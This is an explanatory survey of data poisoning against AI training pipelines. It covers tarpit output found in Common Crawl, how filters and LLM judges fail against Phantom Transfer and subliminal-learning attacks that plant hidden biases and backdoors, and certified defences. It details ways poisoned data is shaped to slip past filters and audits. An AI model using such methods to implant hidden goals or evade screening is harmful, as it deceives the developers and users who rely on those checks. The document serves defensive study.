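Zhang and colleagues measured how much output from poisoning tools and tarpits had reached training data. They searched Reddit discussions for websites that served such output and found eight, all disclosed by their operators or supporters. They then looked for these sites in Common Crawl's monthly releases from January to June 2026 and checked the archived pages.

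The archive contained tool output from three sites, with 704 captures and 564 distinct documents. Only 14 of those documents came from Poison Fountain, while 495 came from Nepenthes, a tarpit that builds sentences by imitating the word patterns of real text, and 55 came from a tarpit that a blogger built. The tools' developers ran all three sites. An independent site that used Poison Fountain did not appear in the archive.

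To see whether such pages had reached a finished training set, the researchers searched the documents from two crawls in FineWeb, a released corpus containing text from Common Crawl up to June 2025. Poison Fountain is too recent to appear there, but Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls. The researchers found one of them among more than 443 million documents, with a capture time that matched the archived page to the second. A single nonsense page is very unlikely to affect a model, but its presence shows that pages from protest sites can reach a training set.

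The researchers also ran fresh samples through their own reconstructions of three public filtering systems. The table gives the share of documents that passed each one.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine, another tarpit | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
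| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

In a hand-checked sample of Poison Fountain's output, 68% of documents contained at least one error, but the filters did not remove documents because of these errors. Most of the rejected text broke a single formatting rule, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. DCLM let little of Poison Fountain's output through, but this is weak evidence that it protects against poison, because it also rejected nearly all ordinary web pages.

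Computer code got through filtering much more easily. A reconstruction of the filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. About two thirds of the poisoned code that passed was faulty. But StarCoder2's data comes from shared code collections, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one.

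Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on this material, so the damage it would do is unknown. A commenter in *Poison Fountain*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, argues that poisoning will not affect recent gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. That may limit the damage, but developers usually start reinforcement learning with a model already trained on web text.

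The easiest response is to block the sites that protesters have publicly disclosed. This would have kept out all 564 documents with almost no loss of coverage or diversity. Obeying website owners' instructions to crawlers would not have been enough, because Nepenthes leaves its maze open to crawlers by default, and Poison Fountain returns generated text even when a crawler requests the file that normally contains those instructions.

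Blocking works only for known sites, and Zhang and colleagues could search only for those. Their count would miss a site owner who quietly sends crawlers to Poison Fountain. Searching the archive for copies of known poison would not help much either, because the service generates new text for each request.

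## Filtering and inspecting data before training

Blocking known sites doesn't stop poison from unidentified ones, so developers also examine the documents themselves. A filter scores each training example, and the developer deletes those with bad scores. Two measures of a filter's performance are its catch rate, the share of poisoned examples it removes, and its false alarm rate, the share of clean examples it removes by mistake.

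### How the main filters decide

Outlier removal is the simplest method. The developer turns each example into a list of numbers, works out what a typical example looks like, and discards the examples furthest from it. For a spam filter, the numbers might be word counts, and an email that repeats "invoice" 500 times would be far from typical. This method removes unusual examples whether or not they are malicious, and it misses poisoned examples that look ordinary.

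Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry proposed for image classifiers in 2018, looks for a group of examples that are all unusual in the same way. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, records its internal representation φ(x) of each example x in a class, and subtracts the class average μ. The next step is to find the direction v along which these differences vary most. Each example then gets the score

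score(x) = ((φ(x) − μ) · v)²

and the developer removes the highest scorers and trains again.

The method works only if poison makes up a sizeable share of the class. If a share ε of the examples sits at distance Δ from the rest, it adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. Suppose Δ is 10 and clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. If 5% of a class is poison, the variance along the poisoned direction rises by 4.75, which makes that direction stand out. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, it rises by only 0.000025, so the direction v will almost certainly reflect something else, such as the difference between recipes and football reports.

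*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes activation clustering as sorting a model's internal representations of each class into two groups and treating the smaller group as poison. Without a further check, this deletes part of every class, including unpoisoned classes. A related method, SPECTRE, estimates what clean examples look like in a way that a few outliers can't distort much, then rescales the data so that unusual directions stand out.

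Deep k-NN compares each example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours and removes the example if they disagree. It removes the altered dog photo described earlier because the photo is labelled "dog" but its representation lies among those of cats. The method depends on the neighbours' labels being right.

A developer can also collect examples that someone has verified as clean and measure how much the rest of the data differs from them. Another option is to prompt a language model with a description of suspicious data and have it check each example. Calling a model on every example is affordable for a fine-tuning set of 50,000, but expensive for a billion web pages.

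A developer can have another model paraphrase every example without having to identify the poison. As with the rewritten web pages, paraphrasing works better against crude triggers than against false claims in fluent prose.

### A billion documents

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would remove 225 poisoned documents and leave 25. It would also discard about 10 million clean documents.

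That would probably stop an attacker who had planted exactly 250 documents, since even 100 were too few in the 250-document study. But the attacker can plant more. If an attack needs n documents to survive and the catch rate is c, the attacker must supply

k = n / (1 − c)

For 250 survivors and a 90% catch rate, k is 2,500, ten times what the attacker would need without the filter. A 99% catch rate would raise k to 25,000. Whether the increase is enough to stop an attack depends on the route the attacker uses. The comment attack needed roughly 6,300 comments on pages that accept them, and a tenfold increase would make that 63,000. Someone posting by hand would give up, but automated tools might still manage it.

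The 10 million clean documents lost are only 1% of the corpus, and ordinary quality filters routinely discard far more. The loss matters if it is concentrated in one kind of text. For example, a filter that flags unusual vocabulary might remove most of the corpus's organic chemistry or a whole dialect.

The false alarms also make it impractical to review what the filter discards. Only about one in 44,000 discarded documents is poisoned. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each document would need about 14 years of full-time work to read them all, so the developer may never learn that there was an attack.

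A filter that does no better than chance removes poisoned and clean documents at the same rate. If it removes 10% of everything, it leaves 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and discards 100 million clean ones. The attacker then needs to insert 278 documents instead of 250 for 250 to remain. The filter does not hinder an attack that depends on the poisoned share of the data, because that share stays the same.

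Some filters do worse than removing text at random. Zhang and colleagues found that the reconstructed FineWeb filters passed a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of unfiltered web pages. In a mixture of the two, those filters would increase the share of poison by up to half.

### Attackers who have a copy of the filter

A filter that catches 90% of the documents in one attack may catch far fewer if the attacker can run the same filter first and keep only the documents that pass. Graf and colleagues assume that their attacker can do this, because several developers have released their filtering tools. Small changes can also be enough to get documents past a filter. Zhang and colleagues found that 16.4% of the generated pages from tarpits survived curation, but that 91.9% survived once every paragraph ended in a full stop.

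In an early study, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated an approximate upper limit on the error that any attack from a broad family could cause when a developer removes outliers and then trains a simple classifier on the remaining data. Under a simple filter, datasets of handwritten digits and of dog and fish photographs were resistant, but an attacker who added 3% poisoned data to a dataset of film reviews could raise the error rate from 12% to 23%.

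The limits hold only if the dataset is large and unusual examples in the clean data have little influence on the model. They also apply only to particular filters and simple models, so they give no guarantee for a language model trained on web text.

The same researchers later attacked a wider range of filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022). They placed the poisoned examples close together, so that each had apparently normal neighbours, and searched only for examples that the filters would accept. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the spam detector's error rate from 3% to 24% and the film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The filters did stop older attacks that were not designed to evade them. Both models performed simple classification tasks, as Draganov and colleagues point out, but the same weakness reappears in language models.

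### When the clean set isn't clean

Filters that compare data with a verified clean set seem to avoid the problem, because the attacker can't change what the developer has already checked. But the developer has to check a lot of data first. According to Han and colleagues, published methods assume the developer has between 100 and 10,000 verified images.

People are bad at this kind of verification. Han and colleagues cite *Meta-Sift* (2023), in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. They missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels but correct labels. *Meta-Sift* also tested five defences that rely on a clean set, and their performance collapsed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One detector did worse than chance with a single poisoned image among 100.

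These two findings are worse together. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of the poison, a "verified" set of 100 random images has about a 58% chance of containing at least one poisoned image, and a set of 1,000 almost certainly contains one.

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026, gets by with far fewer examples because it uses confirmed poison as well as clean data. In the standard setting the developer has only 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on a different public dataset, turns images into lists of numbers so that similar images end up close together. The poison score of a new image x is a weighted vote of the verified images:

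score(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ · exp(τ · sim(x, j)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, sim measures similarity, and τ sets how much the closest images dominate the vote. The developer removes any image with a score of at least 0.5. The verified set has ten clean images for every poisoned one, so an image has to be clearly closer to the poisoned images than to the clean ones to be removed.

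The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images, after poisoning 500 of them. Against three attacks that try to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, so roughly a third to a half of those removed were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Another method, EPIC, matched SAGE against one of these attacks but discarded about 20,000 images.

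Some of the improvement may come from something other than filtering. In one setting, Deep k-NN removed only 19 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. The models' accuracy in that setting also dropped by about five percentage points, even though the filter removed only 0.4% of the data. This suggests that the filtered and unfiltered models differed in more than their training data. The number of poisoned images found is therefore better evidence for SAGE than the fall in attack success.

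Backdoors were harder to stop, and four attacks that had worked on 90% to 94% of images with the trigger still worked on 13% to 46% after SAGE. Such results depend heavily on the attack. Activation clustering cut one backdoor's success rate to 4%, lower than SAGE did, but had almost no effect on the other three. The only method that did well against all four left a model that was about 50% accurate.

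On a larger dataset, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images and reduced attack success from 30% to 10%. This drop is weak evidence because it was only from six successes to two, with 20 trials.

SAGE also requires the developer to have caught some of the poison already. This is plausible after an incident, when investigators have a few confirmed examples, but SAGE doesn't help with an attack that nobody suspects. Choosing the clean examples at random led to 1,500 to 2,200 false alarms, compared with about 200 when they were chosen evenly across classes. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who deliberately makes the poisoned images unlike one another, or with a verified set that contains a mistake. By the calculation above, a set of 20 supposedly clean images would have a 16% chance of including a poisoned one.

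Gupta and Passerone also train their image detector on both clean and poisoned examples, but they use 10% to 50% of the data to do so. A sample that large is realistic only for attacks that researchers can reproduce in bulk.

### Subliminal learning

The filters above all depend on poisoned examples differing from clean ones in a way the filter can measure. Subliminal learning, a 2025 discovery named by Cloud, Le and colleagues, casts doubt on whether this holds for text written by another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiments work.

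In one experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without telling it anything about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then answers "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning. The training data never mentions cats, so neither a human nor a language-model judge could find a reference to them by inspecting it.

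The effect also occurs with ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher model paraphrased existing text faithfully, and the student model still picked up its preference. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. Checking what the text means is therefore a poor defence, and the paper suggests instead testing the model that wrote the data.

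Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. Transmission was strongest for add-ons of moderate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transmission also depended on the instructions placed before each conversation. In one set-up, a student answered "wolf" up to 50.4% of the time when the instructions matched those used in training, but at most 13.1% of the time with no instructions. The figure was 8.9% before training.

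Other results suggest that this transfer is more general. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that preferences transferred to student models in eight new kinds of task. In the summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. Nobody can yet predict well which traits will transfer.

Two obvious countermeasures to subliminal learning have done poorly. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing the prompts still let the trait through in many set-ups. Data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, could in theory identify the examples responsible, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concluded that it does not do so reliably.

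The original version is seriously limited as an attack because the teacher and student normally have to be the same model. When Cloud's team trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will train could do little with it.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer*, which Draganov and colleagues released in February 2026 and later revised, removes that weakness. They imagine an AI company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers to make it more concise. An attacker has tampered with the answers so that the model also develops a hidden bias toward some person, country or religion. The company screens the data before training and audits the model afterwards.

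The researchers started with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions, and had a teacher model that was told to love the target write a short answer to each. They then used about 100 search patterns and three passes by a language-model judge to delete every answer that mentioned the target or hinted at it. The remaining answers look harmless. For example, one answer in the set favouring the United Kingdom explains an API as "A software intermediary."

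The researchers trained four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B) and used four targets. They tested each student with 50 versions of questions such as "Name your favourite country". After training on answers written by Gemma-3, the students named the target 51% of the time on average, and almost never did so after training on clean answers. The preference passed between models from different companies. In the revised version, it also passed to three more students, though the rates ranged from 6% to 96%.

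The paper's count of 11 data-level defences includes a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random, so ten are real defences. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each defence, with Gemma-3 as the teacher. The averages are over the four targets.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 63% |
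| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 63% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 54% |
| Judge told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
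| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
| Isolation Forest (outlier removal) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

Random removal lowered the figure for the UK by ten points, which is probably noise, so most of the other differences mean little. The exceptions are paraphrasing and the classifier. Paraphrasing roughly halved the average but failed completely for the UK. The classifier stopped only the attack favouring Stalin, even though it had learned from thousands of examples of the same four poisons, which no real developer would have.

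The most striking failure was the informed judge, GPT-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model. The researchers told it what the target was, how they had made the data and what suspicious answers looked like, but it flagged only between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Many of the answers it flagged were faintly connected to the target. In the data favouring Catholicism, for example, it removed a recommendation of the film *Silence*, which is about Jesuit missionaries. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned answers but 7.8% of the answers in a clean dataset. At those rates, filtering a mixture of poisoned and clean answers would slightly increase the share of poison.

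This test puts the judge at some disadvantage because the attackers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to delete the data it rated most suspicious. A real attacker could do this too, but might not know which judge the developer uses. A stronger judge might also catch more.

A filter that judges answers one at a time can also fail for a more basic reason. If no answer is more than 1.5 times as likely to occur in the poisoned data as in clean data, the catch rate of any such filter is at most 1.5 times its false alarm rate. A filter that discards 1% of clean answers can then catch at most 1.5% of the poisoned ones. The student can still learn the preference because it trains on thousands of answers and the tiny differences add up. The classifier's performance is consistent with this explanation. In a test with five equally common categories, it was right 40% of the time, compared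 with 20% for guessing.

### What the audits of the poisoned models found

Draganov and colleagues also checked whether the company could notice the change after training. They compared four models poisoned to favour Ronald Reagan with an unpoisoned Gemma-3. In Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another and a third scores the conversation, the unpoisoned model scored 6.4 out of 10 for "needs attention". The poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8, which is too close to be useful for detecting the change.

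The auditors got better results by asking simple questions such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" and having GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged something wrong in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of the unpoisoned one, but it often did not identify the problem. Depending on the student model, it identified an attempt to steer the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of evaluations. It mentioned Reagan in at most 40%.

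The researchers also made a backdoored version, in which mentioning Reagan makes the model favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training examples were clean. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed this backdoor. An audit using direct questions flagged the backdoored GPT-4.1 in 20% of evaluations, GPT-4.1 Mini in 10%, Gemma-3 in 80% and OLMo-2 in none. It flagged the unpoisoned Gemma-3 in 10%. Only the two Gemma-3 models can be compared fairly, and the audit flagged the backdoored one more often, but it never identified the backdoor.

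An ordinary benchmark might have been a better way to detect the poisoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers, but only 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. A developer who expected a score near 56% would have investigated. The drop was much smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the poisoned answers, so an attacker could mostly avoid it by using a better teacher model.

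### How far the result reaches

Unless the paper states otherwise, every example in these datasets was poisoned. This is realistic when a developer takes a whole fine-tuning set from one supplier or has one compromised model write it, but not when a hostile contributor supplies 1% of the data.

The attack's success also depends on the share of examples that are poisoned. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Adding trusted clean data therefore weakens Phantom Transfer, although it did nothing against the backdoor in the 250-document study. When the 5,000 poisoned answers were to open-ended requests, such as "tell me a story", the student named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for less open-ended questions. This may be because the teacher had less freedom in how to answer those.

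Draganov and colleagues trained the open models with LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' doubts about full fine-tuning may apply here too. They trained on short answers and did not measure whether human reviewers could spot the poison. The attack barely worked for some targets, and GPT-4.1 could not produce effective data in favour of Stalin.

### Where filters do work

The same filters succeeded against cruder attacks. In a public collection of backdoor data that uses the word "BadMagick" as its trigger, both the word-frequency filter and the uninformed judge caught every poisoned example. The word-frequency filter raised no false alarms, while the judge wrongly flagged 6% of the examples without the trigger. Both informed filters caught all of another dataset, in which facts about Hitler teach a model to adopt his persona.

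A third dataset uses Israeli dishes as part of a hidden pattern, and the words themselves are not unusual. The word filter, which relies on counting words, caught none of the examples, even with clean data for comparison. A judge that could interpret the words and had been told about the attack caught them all with no false alarms.

Hidden codes are also easy to find with the right information. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks in which a model disguises its answer to a multiple-choice question, for example by naming a particular flower. They gave GPT-5 the full code, and it removed all 1,035 coded examples of each attack and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. The judge in the Phantom Transfer experiment had an equally complete explanation. The results differed because each coded example contains the whole code, whereas an answer like "A software intermediary" carries almost no trace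 of what the teacher was told to love.

Filters are most useful against poison that is visible in single examples, such as rare trigger words, random characters, openly harmful instructions and known codes. They are also useful after an incident, when the developer knows what to search for. For model-written data, it makes more sense to find out which model wrote it, what instructions the model had and who controlled it than to read the answers more closely.

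## Training methods that bound the effect of changed examples

Data filters miss poisoned examples that look like clean ones, but some training methods can still limit the damage. These methods provide a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that changing r or fewer training examples would not alter a given prediction. For example, if a spam filter's classification of an email has a certificate of r = 8, an attacker could not have changed that classification by adding or removing up to eight training examples.

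A filter's prediction about an email can have a certificate and still be wrong. Each certificate covers only one input, so the next email may have a certificate of zero. The guarantee no longer holds if an attacker makes more changes than the certificate covers, and developers rarely know how many changes an attacker has made. It also assumes that the training program runs as written, so it does not protect against someone who edits the data-loading code.

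### A limit on every learner

No training method can tolerate an unlimited share of bad examples. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an attacker who gets to replace each training example with a fixed probability. They proved that if this probability is e/(1 + e) or more, no learner can be sure of getting its error rate below e. For an error rate of 5%, the limit is

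0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 4.8%

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose a spam filter has to choose between two rules. Under rule A, emails about invoices are spam and emails about refunds are not. Rule B reverses these labels. The rules agree on all other emails, and invoice and refund emails make up 5% of real spam and 5% of real ordinary mail.

The attacker replaces 4.8% of the spam examples with emails about refunds if rule A is true, or with emails about invoices if rule B is true. Either way, the examples labelled "spam" are 4.8% invoices, 4.8% refunds and 90.5% undisputed spam. The attacker also tampers with the ordinary mail, adding invoices under rule A and refunds under rule B. Because the training data looks the same under both rules, more of it can't help the filter choose between them. If the filter chooses wrongly, it misclassifies 5% of real spam.

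The theorem requires only two possible rules and four inputs: one that both rules accept, one that both reject, one that only the first accepts, and one that only the second accepts. Almost any useful family of rules meets this condition. The theorem holds however much data or computing power the learner has. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state.

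The theorem also requires the learner to succeed on every possible distribution of data, including the difficult one used in the proof. A developer who knows more about the data might therefore do better than the limit. But a learner needs many more examples as the error rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the error rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs on the order of e/Δ² examples, plus a term that depends on how complex the rules are. For e = 5%, the first term is about 500 when Δ is one percentage point and 50,000 when it is a tenth of a point.

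Random label errors are much easier to tolerate than deliberate tampering. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes well-known results that adapt many efficient learning methods to handle labels that flip at random with any probability below one half.

Keeping tampering below the 4.8% limit doesn't rule out a backdoor, which took only 0.00016% of the training data in the 250-document study. Kearns and Li's theorem is about average error, which a backdoor barely changes. The limits that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated for filtered data have the same weakness. To rule out a backdoor, a developer needs guarantees about individual predictions.

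### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) guarantees a bound on the effect of changed examples by splitting the training data into k parts, training a separate model on each, and taking the models' most common answer. A changed example can then affect only the model trained on its part.

A hash function assigns each example to a part using only the example's content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and divide by k, and the remainder determines the part. Assigning examples to the parts in rotation would let one inserted example move all the later ones into different parts and affect every model. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that the same data always produces the same model.

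Suppose 50 models vote on an image. "Dog" gets 32 votes, "cat" gets 14, and "horse" gets 4. At worst, an inserted or removed example turns one dog vote into a cat vote, which narrows the gap of 18 by two. After eight changes, "dog" still wins by 24 to 22. A ninth could produce a tie at 23, and the result then depends on the tie rule. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class that comes first in a fixed list. The certificate is therefore 9 if "dog" comes before "cat" and 8 otherwise. In general,

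r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 if it doesn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the developer uses whichever rival gives the smallest r.

Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may hash to a different part and affect a second model. A certificate of 8 therefore covers eight insertions but only four replacements.

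The developer can calculate the certificate without a clean dataset. If the training data already contains up to eight poisoned insertions, the certificate shows that removing them would not change the answer. The developer can also calculate it for each input as it arrives and send inputs with close votes to a person.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. An image with a trigger is an input like any other, so a small enough number of poisoned examples can't change the vote on it.

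### What the published certificates cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r. The table gives the r at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. Training times are for one graphics processor training the models one after another.

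| Dataset and size | Models | r at 50% certified accuracy | Accuracy of the vote, no attack | Average accuracy of one model | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 2.4 hours |
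| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% | 5.0 hours |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 2.7 hours |

The largest possible certificate is k/2, so a large r requires many models. But adding models leaves less training data for each one. Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models trained on 20 images each can still produce a sensible majority vote. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 lowered both accuracy and the certificate, because the weaker models' predictions disagreed more often.

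The certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this method gave 89.0% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. The method would suit a developer who trusts the images but not the contractors who label them.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves on the guarantees of earlier methods by using each example to train several models, which are chosen by a fixed pattern. Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data, and its guarantees hold only with a certain probability.

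A chatbot trained from scratch would need a much larger certificate. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer needs at least 500 models. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would give each of 500 models 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the original. Models that small write poorly, and a vote among them is unlikely to make up for it.

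### The lethal dose conjecture

There may be little room to improve on this trade-off with a better method than voting. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, then no defence using a training set of N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones. The constant may differ between tasks.

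Suppose a task needs 1,000 clean examples and the training set has 50,000. Under the conjecture, the limit is around 50 poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. At that level, one example in 1,000 is poisoned, so a random sample of 1,000, just enough to learn the task, will contain one poisoned example on average.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three simplified tasks. In the first, the learner can already sort inputs into groups and only has to learn each group's label. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each answer. In the third, each class forms a round cloud of points, and all the clouds have the same spread. Nobody has proved the conjecture for neural networks trained on real images or text.

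If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, partition voting is close to the best possible defence. When a model needs n examples to learn a task, a developer can split N examples into N/n parts and train a model on each, and the vote will tolerate a number of changes proportional to N/n. Larger certificates would then require models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding automatically altered copies of the images to training, so that each model learned more from the same examples. For similar accuracy, the certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

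The number n of examples needed to learn a prediction depends on the input, so some predictions are much easier to protect than others. A model can learn that Paris is in France from a small sample of the web. If a fact about a village appears on only one page in a billion, learning it takes roughly a billion pages, so under the conjecture a corpus of that size can tolerate only about one poisoned page.

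N/n grows with the training set, but in the 250-document study the number of documents needed for a backdoor did not. The conjecture is about the best possible defence, however, and the study used ordinary training. Both can be true if ordinary training fails to use most of the protection that extra clean data could provide.

### Certificates for language models

A language model chooses one token at a time, and each choice affects all the later ones, so an attacker who changes the first word of an answer may change everything after it. Many changes are harmless, such as "You should" becoming "You could".

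*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. An answer is stable if r changes to the training data can't alter any of its tokens. It is valid if r changes can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to guarantee. In the vote of 32 for "dog", 14 for "cat" and 4 for "horse", nine changes may be enough to stop "dog" winning. Making "horse" win takes at least 14, which would tie it with "dog" at 18 votes each.

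They tested validity on an AI agent that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on each. In the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the agent call a different tool. The theoretical maximum was 250, so the models were almost unanimous. A replacement counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers only about half as many replaced examples. That is still more than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that sufficed for the fine-tuning backdoors in the 250-document study.

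The agent chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning, so about a third of its choices were wrong, regardless of their certificates. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel could cut this to 0.3 seconds but would take far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

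The copies probably voted almost unanimously in large part because they started from the same model and each saw only 100 examples of its own. The certificate covers only changes to the fine-tuning data, which leaves a serious gap. If someone had poisoned the original model's training data, all 500 copies could have the same backdoor and vote for it together.

Certificates were much weaker for preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ghitu and Wicker split a public dataset of such pairs into 20 parts, which limits any single-answer certificate to about 10 changes. With simple voting and OLMo-1B, one of the models, a single change could not alter the first token of the answer on 95% of prompts, but this fell to 46% with nine changes. The guaranteed part of an answer averaged about six tokens against one change and half a token against nine. Guarantees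 against one particular harmful answer covered more tokens, about 21 against one change and nine tokens against nine changes.

Voting can also help where no certificate applies. The researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates allow, using an existing attack that makes a model insert a chosen name or topic into its answers. At the higher of two randomness settings, OLMo-1B mentioned Tesla in 48.9% of answers after ordinary training, compared with 5.7% with voting. This is good evidence that voting works against that attack, but little evidence that it would work against one designed to defeat it.

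### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing too much about any one person in its training data. It adds random noise, for example to the training objective or the finished model, so that no single record has much influence. This also limits the effect of a poisoned record.

A training method is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε). An outcome here can be any set of possible models, such as all those that write gibberish after a certain trigger. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extend this to several changes by making them one at a time. Each change contributes another factor of exp(ε), so after r changes

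P(outcome with tampering) ≤ exp(r · ε) · P(outcome without tampering)

With 250 changed records and ε = 1, the factor is exp(250), a number with 109 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, this rules out nothing. With ε = 0.01, the factor is exp(2.5), or about 12. An outcome that had a 0.1% chance without tampering would have at most a 1.2% chance with it. This would be a strong guarantee against a backdoor, because clean training would almost never produce the backdoor's exact behaviour.

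By the same formula, an attacker must change at least ln(10)/ε records to make an outcome ten times as likely. That is 3 records at ε = 1 and 231 at ε = 0.01.

The bound also depends on what the developer counts as a record. If every 1,000 tokens is a record, the 250 poisoned documents in the 2025 study count as at least 420 records, and the factor at ε = 0.01 rises from 12 to about 67.

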